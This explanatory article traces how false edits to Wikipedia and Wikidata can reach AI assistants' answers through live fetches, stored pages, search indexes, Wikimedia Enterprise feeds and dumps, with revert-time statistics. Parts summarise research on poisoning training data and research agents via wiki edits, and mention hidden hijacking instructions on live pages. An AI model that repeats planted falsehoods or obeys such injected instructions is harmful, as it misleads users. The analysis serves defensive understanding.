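# False Edits to Wikipedia and Other Wikis as a Source of Errors in AI Answers

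## What happens after someone edits a wiki page?

A wiki is a website whose readers can change its pages from their own browsers. The best known is Wikipedia, the encyclopedia that volunteers write and the Wikimedia Foundation, an American non-profit, hosts. Anyone can edit most of its articles, with or without an account, and a change usually goes public the moment its author saves it. Checking comes afterwards. (Some wikis hold certain edits back until a trusted editor has reviewed them, but on English Wikipedia that is the exception.)

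AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini also use text from wikis. Each runs on a large language model, a program trained on a large body of writing to produce text, and many can also search the web while they answer. A false sentence on a wiki can therefore reach someone who never opened the wiki. Whether it does depends on volunteers, bots, search engines and the assistant itself. Following a single edit is the easiest way to see how these interact.

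### One changed date

Suppose Wikipedia has an article about Tarnbrook Scales, a fictional maker of laboratory balances, that gives its founding year as 1968. Someone who is not logged in changes the year to 1958 and publishes the edit.

The software saves the new text as a separate version of the page, called a revision, keeps the earlier ones, and shows readers the latest. Wikipedia's help page *Help:Page history* explains that every article has a page history, which lists the earlier revisions with the date and time of each edit, the editor's name and a short summary if the editor typed one. Editors who had not logged in used to be listed by their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. English Wikipedia now lists them by a temporary account name, as Bri, Soni and Oltrepier reported in *Temporary accounts go live and WMF board member self-suspends* (2025), an article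 in the Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer-run newspaper. So the Tarnbrook history gains one line with a time and a temporary name, and anyone who compares the last two revisions will see the changed digit, though people may not check.

Editors can remove a false edit by reverting it, usually by restoring the previous revision. They can do this by hand, either by retyping the right year or by opening the old revision and saving it again. Wikipedia's help page *Help:Reverting* also describes quicker tools. "Undo" reverses one edit and keeps the later ones, provided that they don't change the same text. "Rollback", which only administrators and some other editors have, removes the latest run of edits by one person with a single click. If someone changes the date in the Tarnbrook article and another volunteer then fixes a comma, rollback can no longer remove the date change. An editor has to correct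 the date separately, because restoring the revision from before the change would also remove the comma fix.

A revert is also an edit, so it creates a new revision. Ordinary visitors then see the new revision, but the 1958 revision stays in the page's history at its own permanent address.

Volunteers and bots (programs that edit automatically) check new edits, a process called patrol. Before an edit is published, an edit filter compares its text with known patterns, such as common insults, and can block it. A task description on Wikimedia Phabricator, the site where Wikimedia's developers plan their work, lists the later checks by speed, with bots first. ClueBot NG has patrolled English Wikipedia since 2010. A newer tool, Automoderator, gives each edit a revert-risk score, which is a model's estimate of the probability that someone will revert it. Automoderator reverts any edit that scores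 above a threshold, which each wiki's community can set, according to a second Phabricator task. A lower threshold removes more false edits but also more honest ones. A bot will probably leave a change from 1968 to 1958 alone, because it looks much like an honest correction.

Human volunteers come next. Some watch the recent changes page, which lists the latest edits across the whole wiki. According to Wikipedia's help page *Help:Recent changes*, they can filter the list to show, for example, only edits by newcomers or edits to articles about living people. Others rely on a watchlist, a personal list of pages whose changes they want to see. If the volunteer who wrote the Tarnbrook article still has it on a watchlist and still logs in, the false year may not last long. Otherwise, it stays until an editor who is browsing for some other reason notices it, which the developers call slow patrolling.

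Administrators, who are experienced volunteers selected by the community, have stronger tools. According to a Wikimedia Foundation document published by the British regulator Ofcom, they can block accounts from editing, temporarily protect pages and delete pages. Protection closes a page to some or all editors; the mildest common form shuts out only accounts that are very new or have made few edits. Administrators mostly use blocks and protection after trouble has already happened. They tend to protect the pages that vandals hit often, and an article about a small manufacturer of balances is unlikely to be among them. Neither measure repairs the text, so even if an administrator blocked the account and protected the page, 1958 would stay in the article until somebody changed it back.

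### Insults, wrong dates and invented subjects

How the patrol performs depends a great deal on what kind of false edit it faces.

Obvious vandalism is a damaging edit that a reader can recognise without knowing the subject. If the visitor had replaced Tarnbrook's founding year with an obscenity, a reader who knew nothing about laboratory balances would have recognised it as vandalism. Wikipedia's essay on obvious vandalism describes these as cases in which "no reasonable person could possibly disagree", a test it takes from the site's rules on bans. Editors may revert such edits with little explanation, and filters and bots can detect many of them from the wording alone.

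The 1958 edit is a subtle alteration, a small and plausible false change inside an otherwise sound article. An opinion piece in The Signpost (2013) called such edits fabrication, distinguished them from visible vandalism, and warned that they might be spreading even as visible vandalism declined. One example is an invented claim in the article on Amelia Bedelia, a character in American children's books, which stood for years until one of the people responsible admitted to it. The Signpost's *News and notes* (2014) reported that many people had noticed the claim and none had suspected it. A watchlist or a busy readership would not have helped much, because people check a sentence only after someone doubts it, and a plausible sentence gives no particular reason for doubt.

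A hoax article is a whole article about something that does not exist, which in the Tarnbrook case is a company that nobody ever founded. Wikipedians use "hoax" more loosely, and The Signpost applied the word to the Amelia Bedelia edit, which added a false claim to a genuine article. Starting a hoax article on English Wikipedia takes slightly more effort than editing an existing one. In 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler found that his Wikipedia biography linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy. In the aftermath, according to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, Wikipedia restricted the creation of new pages to registered users, so the visitor who changed Tarnbrook's date without logging in could not have created the Tarnbrook article.

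Editors can correct a wrong date by restoring an earlier revision, but a hoax article has no sound revision to restore, so an administrator has to delete the page. Wikipedia's guideline *Do not create hoaxes* advises against haste except in blatant cases, because editors have sometimes mistaken obscure subjects for hoaxes. Editors normally mark the page as a suspected hoax and open a discussion about deleting it. In the meantime, the text usually stays where readers and software can find it.

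Deleting an article, unlike reverting an edit, also hides its history from the public, which makes research harder. Kumar, West and Leskovec (2016) studied hoaxes on English Wikipedia, but they could see most of the deleted articles only under a non-disclosure agreement and could publish only a smaller set, according to the project's data page, Stanford SNAP's *Wikipedia hoaxes*. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* (2023) lists a good deal of work on vandalism but says that little is known about hoaxes, and this limited access may be part of the reason.

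Kumar and colleagues also distinguish disinformation, which someone makes up to deceive, from misinformation, which someone passes on believing it is true. The distinction matters to Wikipedia, which can block a hoaxer but should not block a volunteer who misread a footnote. However, the editor's intent does not change the text an AI assistant receives. If the Tarnbrook visitor had mistyped the year by accident, the page would contain the same wrong year.

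### From the page to the assistant

An assistant can get the false year by two quite different routes.

One is training, in which a language model processes a vast collection of text before its release and adjusts its internal numbers to predict that text better. After training, the model has only those numbers and no stored pages to look up. The Wikipedia text in such a collection typically comes from a dump, a periodic downloadable snapshot of a whole wiki. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) points out that if a false edit is on the page when the snapshot copies it, the false text stays in that snapshot, however soon a volunteer reverts the edit on the live site. The model may still not learn the false year, since Tarnbrook's catalogues and its trade press presumably all give 1968, and a single contrary sentence may have no effect. But if the model does learn it,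 later corrections on Wikipedia won't change a model that has finished training.

The other route is live retrieval, in which the assistant searches the web or fetches pages while answering. If somebody asks when Tarnbrook Scales began, the assistant sends a query to a search engine and gets back a list of links, each with a short extract. It may answer from the extracts alone. Those come from an index copy, the version of the page that the search engine stored at its last visit, so they can be out of date. Or the assistant may make a live fetch, a request for the page at the moment of the question, which should return roughly what a human visitor would see at that time.

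Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied assistants that take this second route repeatedly for a single question, running a series of searches and then writing a report with citations. They contrast these assistants with an older design in which a model consults a fixed store of documents assembled in advance. A chatbot that searches a stored copy of Wikipedia still looks things up as it answers, but what it finds is as old as the copy, and a revert on the live site doesn't affect its results until somebody updates the copy.

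### Four conditions for a false answer

For the visitor's edit to turn into a wrong answer about Tarnbrook, four things have to happen.

1. The edit stays up for some time.
2. While it is up, a system captures it. Capture here means the copying of a false revision by a crawler (the program that a search engine sends round to collect pages), by a live fetch or by a dump.
3. The assistant selects that copy, out of everything it could use, as material for its answer.
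4. The assistant repeats the false claim.

Each condition can fail while the others hold. The edit might stay up for months without anyone asking about Tarnbrook. If someone does ask, the assistant might use the company's own website instead. It might open the Wikipedia article but answer a question about the firm's products without mentioning the year. Or it might find that two sources disagree and give both dates. Zhang and colleagues list several reasons why a page that searches return repeatedly can still have no effect: it may rank too low, or the system may cut it short or filter it out. They therefore count separately whether the altered text came back to the assistant, whether the report cited the page, and whether the report mentioned the planted name, which it may not do even if it cites the page.

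In symbols, for a given edit and a given question:

P(false answer) = P(capture) × P(selection, given capture) × P(repetition, given selection)

Survival time, the time between a false edit and its removal from the public page, affects the first factor, P(capture). To calculate P(capture), multiply the probability of each possible survival time by the chance that some system copies the page within that time, then add the results. A short survival time makes capture less likely but not impossible, and reverting the edit does not correct copies already made. In an early case, sites that republished Wikipedia's articles kept showing the false Seigenthaler biography for weeks after Wikipedia had corrected its own page.

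A hoax article that lasts for years has the opposite profile. It is almost certain to be captured, but more likely to fail at selection. Crawlers request any address, including those of less popular pages, according to *Bot traffic at Wikimedia*, a set of Wikimedia Foundation slides about automated visitors. *The role of online attention in the supply of disinformation in Wikipedia* reports, citing Kumar and colleagues, that hoaxes on average have fewer links to other articles and fewer readers than genuine articles do, and an assistant has little reason to look up a subject that nobody asks about. When somebody does ask, though, the hoax may be the only page on the subject. If it describes an invented company, an assistant can't find a true founding year in other sources, as it could for Tarnbrook.

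These probabilities are separate but not independent. A well-known article has more volunteers watching it, which shortens the life of a false edit, but it also attracts more questions, which raises the chance that an assistant will fetch it before the edit is removed. An obscure article probably has fewer watchers and attracts fewer questions. Multiplying an average survival time from one set of pages by an average repetition rate from another would therefore be a mistake.

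Assistants can also give different answers from the same page, depending on when their copies of it were made. Suppose a search engine's crawler copies the Tarnbrook article in the morning, and a volunteer spots the false edit after lunch and restores 1968. An assistant that fetches the article later that afternoon gets the right year, but another answering the same question at the same time from a search extract may still give 1958.

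## How does wiki text reach AI assistants, and how old is the copy?

An assistant reads a copy of a wiki's text, not the wiki's own database. The copy may have left Wikipedia's servers a second ago, or it may come from a search engine's last visit, a page the assistant's maker saved earlier, or a file somebody downloaded last month. The effect of a false edit depends on which revision the copy holds and what replaces that copy after a volunteer reverts the edit. Wikimedia documents its side of this process fairly well, but AI companies publish much less about theirs.

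### Opening the page

A live fetch is in principle the freshest route. OpenAI says in its overview of crawlers that its ChatGPT-User program may visit a page when someone asks ChatGPT a question, but doesn't crawl the web automatically. Anthropic describes its Claude-User similarly. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, has Perplexity-User, which fetches specific addresses when a user's request calls for them, according to Can AI See It's *Perplexity-User*, an entry in a software vendor's bot directory.

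Even these visits often get a stored copy, because Wikimedia keeps finished pages on a content delivery network, a set of servers in several places that hand out copies. According to Wikimedia's technical documentation page *CDN*, when somebody edits a page, the wiki software sends a purge command and the servers discard their copies of it. The next visitor gets the new revision. A revert sets off the same purge, so an assistant that fetches the Tarnbrook article shortly after a volunteer restores 1968 should get 1968. Wikimedia gives no figure for how long a purge takes, so it's less clear how soon after the revert this holds.

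If a purge misses a cached copy, that copy can remain for about a day, the longest that either layer of the network keeps a page before checking for a newer one. Purges can miss copies of pages whose titles contain parentheses, because these pages have more than one valid address and Wikimedia sends the purge to only one. A visitor who uses another form of the address may get the earlier text.

Some copies stay out of date for longer. On Wikimedia Phabricator, a user complained that one interface of Wikivoyage, Wikimedia's travel guide, still served "an ancient version" of its page on Uzbekistan. A maintainer cleared the copy by hand, but the user then found the same problem on another page. The interface is separate from the ordinary web address, so the case is weak evidence about normal fetches. However, a program that reads a wiki through such an interface could receive very old text without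 any sign that something is wrong.

Whether an assistant can open a page depends partly on the model. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists three actions: searching the web, opening a page, and searching within a page. Only reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, can do the last two. Other models rely on what the search returns.

Claude has a different restriction. According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool*, also a guide for developers, it can fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the conversation, either typed by the user or returned by an earlier search or fetch. This makes it harder for someone to trick the model into sending out private data inside a made-up address. Unless the user supplies the link, a search index has to find the Tarnbrook article before Claude can open it. Even if the index is weeks out of date, it can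 still lead Claude to a fresh copy of the page.

### Pages that the assistant's maker has saved

An assistant that fetches a Wikipedia page may receive a stored copy without contacting Wikipedia's servers. Anthropic warns that its tool stores fetched pages to save time and avoid repeat requests, and that the text it returns may not be the latest version. Anthropic manages the storage automatically and may change the rules. It doesn't specify how long a page stays in storage, or whether a page fetched for one customer can be used in another customer's answer. Each result includes a retrieval time, but Anthropic doesn't explain whether a stored page keeps the time of the original download or gets a new one.

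In Classmethod's *Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, a software developer describes a case in which Claude probably read an outdated copy of a web page. When asked about a size limit in Slack (the workplace messaging program), ChatGPT gave the figures in Slack's official documentation, 201 rows and 20,000 characters. Claude linked to the correct page but kept giving 101 rows and 10,000 characters, even after the developer switched models and had it look again. The developer concluded that an old stored copy was the most likely cause, though nobody outside Anthropic could have confirmed it. If that is right, asking again is a poor way to check a doubtful answer, because the assistant may read the same copy. According to the same account, developers who use Claude through its API (the interface through which other programs call it) can tell the tool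 to skip the stored copy, but someone chatting with an assistant probably wouldn't know that it was using one.

OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* describes a mode for certain business, school and government customers in which ChatGPT searches only pages that OpenAI has already indexed or saved. The mode is on by default for some regulated customers. OpenAI does not promise a refresh schedule for any particular address and warns that results may not show when it saved a page. It recommends another source for anyone who needs to know what a page contained at a given moment.

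Whether an assistant reads stored pages or the live web depends on the product. Vaughan (2026), *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration*, explains that Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, searches a stored index by default in its standard modes and defaults to the live web only when the user has given it unrestricted access. For agents that developers build themselves, OpenAI's *Web search* settings default to live access, with stored pages as an option. Amazon offers a similar choice on Bedrock, its service for running AI models. According to AWS's *Web search*, if a model on Bedrock requests the live web without permission, it answers from stored pages and reports that it couldn't get outside access.

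Companies have a security reason to prefer stored pages, because a live page may contain hidden instructions written to hijack the assistant. Vaughan presents the stored index as a way to reduce that risk, though its pages are less current. A stored copy can either shield users from a false wiki edit or keep the error in circulation. If OpenAI saved the Tarnbrook article before the visitor changed the date, the user is protected while the false edit is up, but if it saved the article an hour after the change, the user may keep getting 1958 long after the volunteer has corrected it.

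### What search engines have stored

OpenAI's crawler for its search index is OAI-SearchBot, and Anthropic's is Claude-SearchBot. Both companies explain what their crawlers are for and how a website can block them. Neither says how often its crawler revisits a page or mentions any way for an edit to trigger a new visit. A correction therefore reaches the index when the crawler next returns.

According to OpenAI's overview, its search systems may need about 24 hours to adjust after a site changes its robots.txt, the file in which a site's owner lists what crawlers may visit. That figure does not cover how soon the index picks up a new sentence on a page. For the stored pages behind offline search, OpenAI says that some content updates quickly and that the schedule depends on the site, its popularity and technical factors such as crawler access. It also lists rarely visited pages among those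 likely to be missing or stale. The stored copy of an article about a small maker of balances would presumably take longer to update than that of an article about a head of government, but how much longer is unknown.

The crawl frequency of PerplexityBot, Perplexity's search crawler, is undocumented, according to Can AI See It. Google's assistants can draw on Google Search, and Microsoft's can draw on Bing. There too, the age of an extract depends on when the search engine last processed the page. Search engines generally revisit busy, fast-changing pages more often than quiet ones, so an average over the whole web would be a poor guide to how old the copy of a single wiki article is.

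OpenAI has a separate crawler, GPTBot, for pages that it may use in training. If a site admits both crawlers, OpenAI may use one crawl for both search and training. A visit made while Tarnbrook's year read 1958 could therefore put the error in both a search extract and a training text. The next visit would correct the extract, but the training text would keep the error.

Independent measurements of the delay between a page edit and a changed answer are scarce, partly because outsiders can't see which copy an assistant used. LLMrefs' *OpenAI is quietly building a hidden cached index for ChatGPT Search*, a blog post from a marketing-software firm, proposes a partial test for website owners. The owner asks an OpenAI model about a page with live access switched on, waits a few minutes, and asks again with live access off. If the model can now read the page, OpenAI has stored it. The owner then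 switches live access back on, asks once more, and checks the server's log for a new visit from ChatGPT-User. If there is none, the model probably used the stored copy. Because this is only a method, from a firm with a product to sell, it is no substitute for a measured delay. Ordinary editors also can't use it directly on Wikipedia, because they have no access to the server logs.

### The feeds that Wikimedia supplies

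Companies can get Wikipedia's text without crawling the site. Wikimedia Enterprise, the Wikimedia Foundation's commercial service, delivers articles individually, in bulk or as a continuous stream. Most major AI developers had signed up after new deals in January 2026, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in a discussion on the forum Lemmy. The person who quoted it pointed out that Wikipedia's text was already free to reuse and that the companies pay for convenient access. A deal doesn't show how recent a company's copy is, because Enterprise customers can receive anything from a live stream to a monthly file.

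The stream, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Realtime API*, is the fastest of these services. It sends an update when someone creates, edits or renames an article, and a separate notice when an administrator deletes one. In the documentation's sample update, the service published a change to an article about a season of *MasterChef* between four and five seconds after the edit. One example can't establish the usual delay, but it does indicate the order of magnitude.

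The stream carries false edits as fast as corrections. A customer that copies every update would show 1958 within seconds of the visitor's edit and 1968 within seconds of the revert, so it would show the error for about as long as Wikipedia did. Wikimedia Enterprise's *What are the advantages of using the Realtime API* recommends the stream for products that vandalism could affect, presumably because the repairs arrive quickly. Wikimedia Enterprise's *More Data with every Article Revision and Probability of Revert* suggests that customers can also hold back an edit that looks likely to be reverted and wait for the next revision.

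Customers who don't want a permanent connection can collect the changes in hourly files. Since July 2025 each file has covered one hour, whereas earlier files accumulated all changes since midnight, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog*. The stream can replay the last 48 hours, and Wikimedia generally keeps the hourly files for up to 72 hours. A customer whose system fails for a week may therefore miss the revert of the Tarnbrook edit and keep 1958 until someone edits the article again or the customer loads a complete new copy.

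Wikimedia Enterprise's *Getting Started* explains that the on-demand service returns the current version of a single article when the customer requests it, so the text should be about as fresh as a live fetch. However, Wikimedia Enterprise's *Best Practices* advises customers to store the response if they expect to need the same article repeatedly. This makes sense because free accounts have a monthly quota, but it creates another copy, whose age depends on the customer's settings.

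For training data and search indexes, the same guide recommends snapshots, which contain every article on a wiki in one file. According to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*, free accounts get a new snapshot on the first day of each month, and paying customers can get one as often as every day. Wikimedia starts producing the files at midnight UTC and recommends collecting them between four and eight in the morning. If a customer always loads the newest file promptly, the text is on average about half a day old with daily snapshots and about two weeks old with monthly ones.

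Suppose a snapshot copies the Tarnbrook article with the false year, 1958, and a volunteer restores 1968 at 6:20 that morning. A customer on the stream should have the right year almost at once, and one who collects hourly files should have it soon after 7:00. Someone who relies on daily snapshots will have 1958 until the next day's file. Someone with a free account will have 1958 for a month if the snapshot was the monthly one, and otherwise will never receive it.

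Snapshots may also contain a small number of pages that administrators have already deleted, which can include hoax articles. Wikimedia tells customers to wait for the next snapshot, which will leave those pages out. On a free account, that takes another month.

### Wikidata and knowledge graphs

Some answers come from a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a company and its founding year. Wikimedia runs one called Wikidata, which volunteers edit much as they edit Wikipedia. Google and Microsoft have their own, which combine facts from many sources and can supply the fact boxes beside search results.

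A Wikidata entry and a Wikipedia article are separate pages with separate histories, so a volunteer who restores 1968 in the Tarnbrook article doesn't correct a false year in the Wikidata entry. An error in Wikidata can also appear in Wikipedia, because some articles contain templates, reusable blocks of text or layout, that display values straight from Wikidata. According to a task description on Wikimedia Phabricator, changes to templates and Wikidata items also trigger purges of the articles that depend on them. Readers and live fetches then get the new value, although the article's history shows no new edit. Wikimedia Enterprise's list of events doesn't make clear whether such a change counts as an update to the article in the stream.

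Companies can now follow Wikidata through Enterprise, which added single lookups and a live stream in March 2026. In September it added snapshots and hourly files, and extended its coverage to every item in what Wikimedia calls the Main Graph. The Main Graph has more than 70 million items and leaves out roughly 45 million entries for scholarly articles. As with Wikipedia, snapshots are available daily at best for paying customers and monthly for free accounts. The Wikidata services are still in testing, with no performance guarantee.

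Wikimedia can document when it releases a corrected fact from Wikidata, but not when another company adds the correction to its knowledge graph. That company may load Wikidata rarely, prefer another source for founding years, or have already combined the false value with facts from elsewhere. The knowledge graph is therefore one of the hardest routes for outsiders to date, even though Wikidata's release of the correction is public.

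### Dumps

Dumps are the oldest of Wikimedia's bulk services, and anyone can download them. Until January 2026, Wikimedia generated them on the 1st and 20th of each month, as a developer explained in Wikimedia Phabricator's *SQL metadata files problem*; now it generates them only on the 1st. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (2026) records the Foundation's 12 January decision to make the change. The 20 January run didn't start, and when users asked why, a developer conceded that the change should have been announced first.

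Since the change, when a dump captures an error, the next dump that might correct it is a month away, compared with at most about nineteen days under the old schedule. But there are also half as many dumps that could copy a false edit.

Wikimedia also replaced the system that produces the files. The new files, called Content File Exports, come in one version with the current revision of each page and another with the full history. They draw on an internal table of current revisions that Wikimedia updates daily, according to a project report on Wikimedia Phabricator. Wikimedia has deprecated the older system's full-content and full-history files, but that system still produces one widely used file, which contains the text of articles and templates.

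The current version contains the false 1958 only if that revision was the latest when the export copied the page. The history version contains every public revision, so it will include the 1958 revision even if a bot reverted it within a minute, along with the revert. Someone who builds a training collection from the history without keeping only the latest revision of each page would take in a lot of vandalism that Wikipedia's readers hardly ever saw.

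People who want pages as readers see them, with templates filled in, now have to get them from Wikimedia Enterprise. Wikimedia directs them there from its download page and keeps only an archive of older files. One user objected on Wikimedia Phabricator that what used to be a single download now requires a separate account, an access token and several requests. Some small projects may keep using an old file because of this, though nobody seems to have counted them.

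A downloaded dump doesn't update when someone corrects the wiki. Whoever downloaded it has to fetch the next dump and rebuild whatever they made from it. That could be done overnight for a search tool that runs on a stored Wikipedia, but a language model needs further training.

### How often assistants cite Wikipedia

All these routes matter more if assistants rely heavily on Wikipedia. The usual way to estimate this is to count citations, but published shares differ a good deal, partly because they are shares of different things. In an invented sample of 100 answers, 60 involve a web search. Those 60 answers contain 240 links, and 20 of them link to Wikipedia, with 24 Wikipedia links in total. Wikipedia accounts for 10% of all links, but it appears in 20% of all answers and in a third of the answers that involved a search. If the ten most cited websites together received 80 links, Wikipedia's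 share of the top ten is 30%. A headline could report any of these figures as Wikipedia's share.

Differences between products also affect how often Wikipedia is counted as a source. OpenAI's older search models for developers always search before responding, while its newer interface lets the model respond without searching. OpenAI also notes that a model often consults more sources than it cites, so a study that counts visible links will miss any Wikipedia article the model consulted but didn't cite. Developers can also block sites. OpenAI's sample code for a question about a diabetes drug blocks Reddit, Quora and Wikipedia.

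Citation shares also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's guide gives 23 July 2026 as the shutdown date for its preview search models, so shares measured on those models describe a product that developers can no longer use. A citation share is informative only when reported with the product, the date, the mix of questions and what was counted. Even then, it leaves out what a model learned from Wikipedia in training, which normally produces no link, and what it took from other websites that had copied an article.

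### Age of the copy by route

The ages below refer to the text at the moment when an assistant or a company receives it. Any further storage adds to them.

| Route | Typical age of the copy | What brings a correction | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live fetch from Wikipedia | Current revision; up to about a day old if a purge misses | The revert itself, through a purge | Good documentation, but no published purge times |
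| Assistant maker's stored pages | Unknown | Expiry or a new fetch, on undisclosed rules | Poor: official warnings and one developer's account |
| Search index and extracts | Unknown, and probably longer for little-read pages | The crawler's next visit | Poor: no published revisit times |
| Enterprise stream | Seconds | The revert itself | Good documentation; one sample event for the delay |
| Enterprise hourly files | Up to an hour or slightly more | The next file | Good documentation |
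| Enterprise on-demand service | Current revision | A new request | Good documentation; customers' storage times unknown |
| Enterprise snapshots | Up to a day (paid) or a month (free) | The next snapshot | Good documentation |
| Knowledge graphs of other companies | Unknown | The company's next import, if it uses the corrected value | Poor beyond Wikidata's own schedule |
| Public dumps | Up to a month at download; often much longer in a trained model | The next dump, then a rebuild or new training | Good on the schedule, poor on which dump a given model used |

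## How quickly is ordinary vandalism removed?

A crawler, a live fetch or a dump can copy a false edit only while it is on the page, so it matters how long such edits last. On English Wikipedia, editors and bots make about half of their reverts within five minutes of the edit and about a tenth after more than a day. These figures omit false edits that nobody has noticed and reverted, so they are a better guide to obvious vandalism, such as insults, than to subtle errors, such as wrong dates.

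### Timing a revert

A page's history records the date and time of every revision, so a false edit's survival time is the time of the revert minus the time of the edit. The hard part is identifying which revisions are reverts and which edits they undid.

One method is to look for identity reverts, edits that return a page to exactly the text it had before. Software computes a hash of each revision, a short code that is the same for identical texts and practically never the same for different ones, and looks for repeats. *WPTokens* (2026), a dataset built from the full history of French Wikipedia, counts a revision as a revert if its hash matches that of any of the 15 revisions before it, and counts everything in between as reverted. *Creating, Destroying, and Restoring Value in Wikipedia* (Priedhorsky, Chen and colleagues, 2007) also used a limit of 15 revisions when looking for damage, to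 exclude cases where someone restores a very old version of an article and labels this as vandalism repair.

Suppose the visitor changes Tarnbrook's founding year at 9:00, another reader fixes a comma at 11:50, and a volunteer spots the wrong year at noon. If the volunteer restores the revision from before 9:00, the method correctly gives the false year a survival time of three hours, but it also counts the harmless comma fix as reverted. If the volunteer instead retypes 1968 and keeps the comma, the new text matches no earlier revision and the method finds no revert. This second case may be uncommon, since Priedhorsky and colleagues cite a count by Kittur and colleagues in which 94% of recognisable reverts were identity reverts. However, that count would have missed corrections made without an explanation, because they were not recognisable as reverts.

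Another method is to search edit summaries for words such as "rv" or "revert". *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* uses this method and assumes that each revert undid the edit immediately before it. In the Tarnbrook example, that would put the false year's survival time at ten minutes instead of three hours. The paper acknowledges that the assumption makes some survival times too short.

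Priedhorsky and colleagues tested how well edit summaries identify damage. Three judges looked at 676 reverted revisions without seeing the reverting editor's summary, and by majority vote classed only 60% as damaged. The rest included content disputes and editors who had changed their minds about their own work. The researchers then tried a filter that accepted either an explicit mention of vandalism or signs of an anti-vandalism tool. It found 62% of the damaged revisions, and 77% of the revisions it selected were damaged. A stricter filter that accepted only explicit mentions was right slightly more often, at 80%, but found just 17% of the damage. A curve built from summaries therefore misses much of the damage and includes some ordinary disagreement.

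Wikipedia now also tags edits that someone later reverts. The tag doesn't record when the revert happened or who made it, so Zhou, Chen and Budak had to search the page histories for the reverting edit. They found it for 98.6% of 16,381 tagged edits (*Who Benefits from Wikipedia's Growth Mentorship?*, 2026).

Some reverts have nothing to do with vandalism. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (2018) timed cases in which one bot reverted another. On English Wikipedia, the median time to revert was 138 days and the mean was 355 days. A study of vandalism that included these cases would show a misleadingly long tail of removal times.

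### Half within five minutes

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* gives the most useful recent curve of removal times, covering edits to English Wikipedia from January 2021 to June 2022. All its figures are approximate.

| Time since the edit | Share of reverts already made |
|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 50% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 68% |
| 1 day | 90% |

Half the reverts happen within five minutes of the edit, but only about 3% happen between half an hour and an hour. An edit that lasts that long has probably got past the bots and the volunteers who watch recent changes, so it stays until someone notices it while checking a watchlist or reading the article. Of the eventually reverted edits that last an hour, about three in ten (10% out of 32%) last more than a day.

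The paper also gives a mean of 2.5 hours, thirty times the median. A few very slow reverts can raise the mean this much without changing the median. For example, if ten edits lasted 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 20 minutes, 2 hours, 8 hours and 10 days, the median would be five minutes, halfway between the fifth and sixth values, but the mean would be about 25 hours, almost entirely because of the 10-day edit.

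The median is the better guide to how long a single act of vandalism is likely to last. The mean is more useful for estimating how much false text is on the site at any given moment, because long-lived edits account for most of the total time that vandalism stays up. In the invented example, the ten-day edit alone accounts for about 96% of that time.

The true mean is probably higher than 2.5 hours, which is best read as a rough lower limit. If 10% of reverts take more than a day, they add at least 2.4 hours to the mean (0.10 × 24). The 22% that take between an hour and a day add at least another 0.22 hours, bringing the total to 2.6. Rounding could explain the small gap between 2.5 and 2.6, but this minimum assumes that every edit in the slowest tenth lasted exactly one day. If those edits lasted three days on average, the mean would be more than seven hours.

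### Newcomers' mistakes

Zhou and colleagues report a much longer median time to revert, 105 minutes, for a different group of edits, those made by newcomers to English Wikipedia who had asked a volunteer mentor a question between May 2021 and April 2026. The researchers followed each newcomer for two weeks after the reply, or after a comparable wait if no reply came. They were studying whether newcomers edit more after getting an answer, and timed reverts only to check the quality of the edits.

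In those two weeks, 12,666 of the newcomers' article edits were reverted within 48 hours. When other editors did the reverting, the median time was 105 minutes. In 1,375 cases the newcomers reverted themselves, after a median of one minute, mostly to fix small mistakes or remove test edits. Counting these self-reverts with the others would make patrolling look faster than it is.

The difference between five minutes and 105 doesn't show that patrol has slowed down. These newcomers had asked a mentor a question, usually about editing, and most were not vandals. Their mistakes would be harder for a bot to detect than obscenities. The two studies also identify reverts differently, and the 48-hour limit leaves out the slowest ones. Roughly a fifth of the reverts that Zhou and colleagues traced seem to have come after that limit, so the median for all reverts by other editors would be higher than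 105 minutes.

The 105-minute figure may still be more relevant for subtle alterations such as Tarnbrook's changed year, which looks more like a newcomer's honest mistake than an insult.

### Earlier measurements and the bots

In 2004, Viégas and colleagues studied mass deletions, in which someone removes all or nearly all of an article's text. They found a median repair time of 2.8 minutes, according to Priedhorsky and colleagues. Other kinds of vandalism probably lasted longer, because few are as obvious as an empty page.

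Priedhorsky and colleagues measured damage to Wikipedia by the number of times people viewed it. They estimated traffic from a month of 2007 server logs, assuming that articles' relative popularity had stayed roughly the same. They found about 2.1 million incidents of damage between September 2002 and October 2006. Editors repaired 42% of these within a single estimated view, but 11% lasted for more than 100 views, and 1,260 incidents lasted for more than 10,000. About one page view in 270 showed a damaged article over the whole period, compared with one in 150 in October 2006.

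The most-viewed incident was in the article "Message", where someone deleted all the text. The article stayed blank for 35 hours and received about 120,000 views in that time. It was the top Google result for its title, but people edited it only about once every 19 days. Priedhorsky and colleagues found essentially no correlation between how often people view an article and how often they edit it. An article on a subject that people often ask AI assistants about may therefore have few editors repairing it.

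A revert can also fix only part of the damage. In October 2005 someone replaced the introduction to the article on the actor Daniel Baldwin with false text describing him as a college student and a liar. Another editor removed the false text the next day but didn't restore the introduction, which stayed missing until February 2006.

The share of damaged views grew exponentially until about June 2006, when bots that repair vandalism came into wide use, and then dropped sharply. Priedhorsky and colleagues thought it too early to judge the lasting effect. Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, could test a bot's effect better because ClueBot NG went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time. They compared English Wikipedia with and without the bot and found that the time to revert almost doubled during the outages. Other editors and tools eventually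 reverted the edits that the bot would have caught, but much more slowly.

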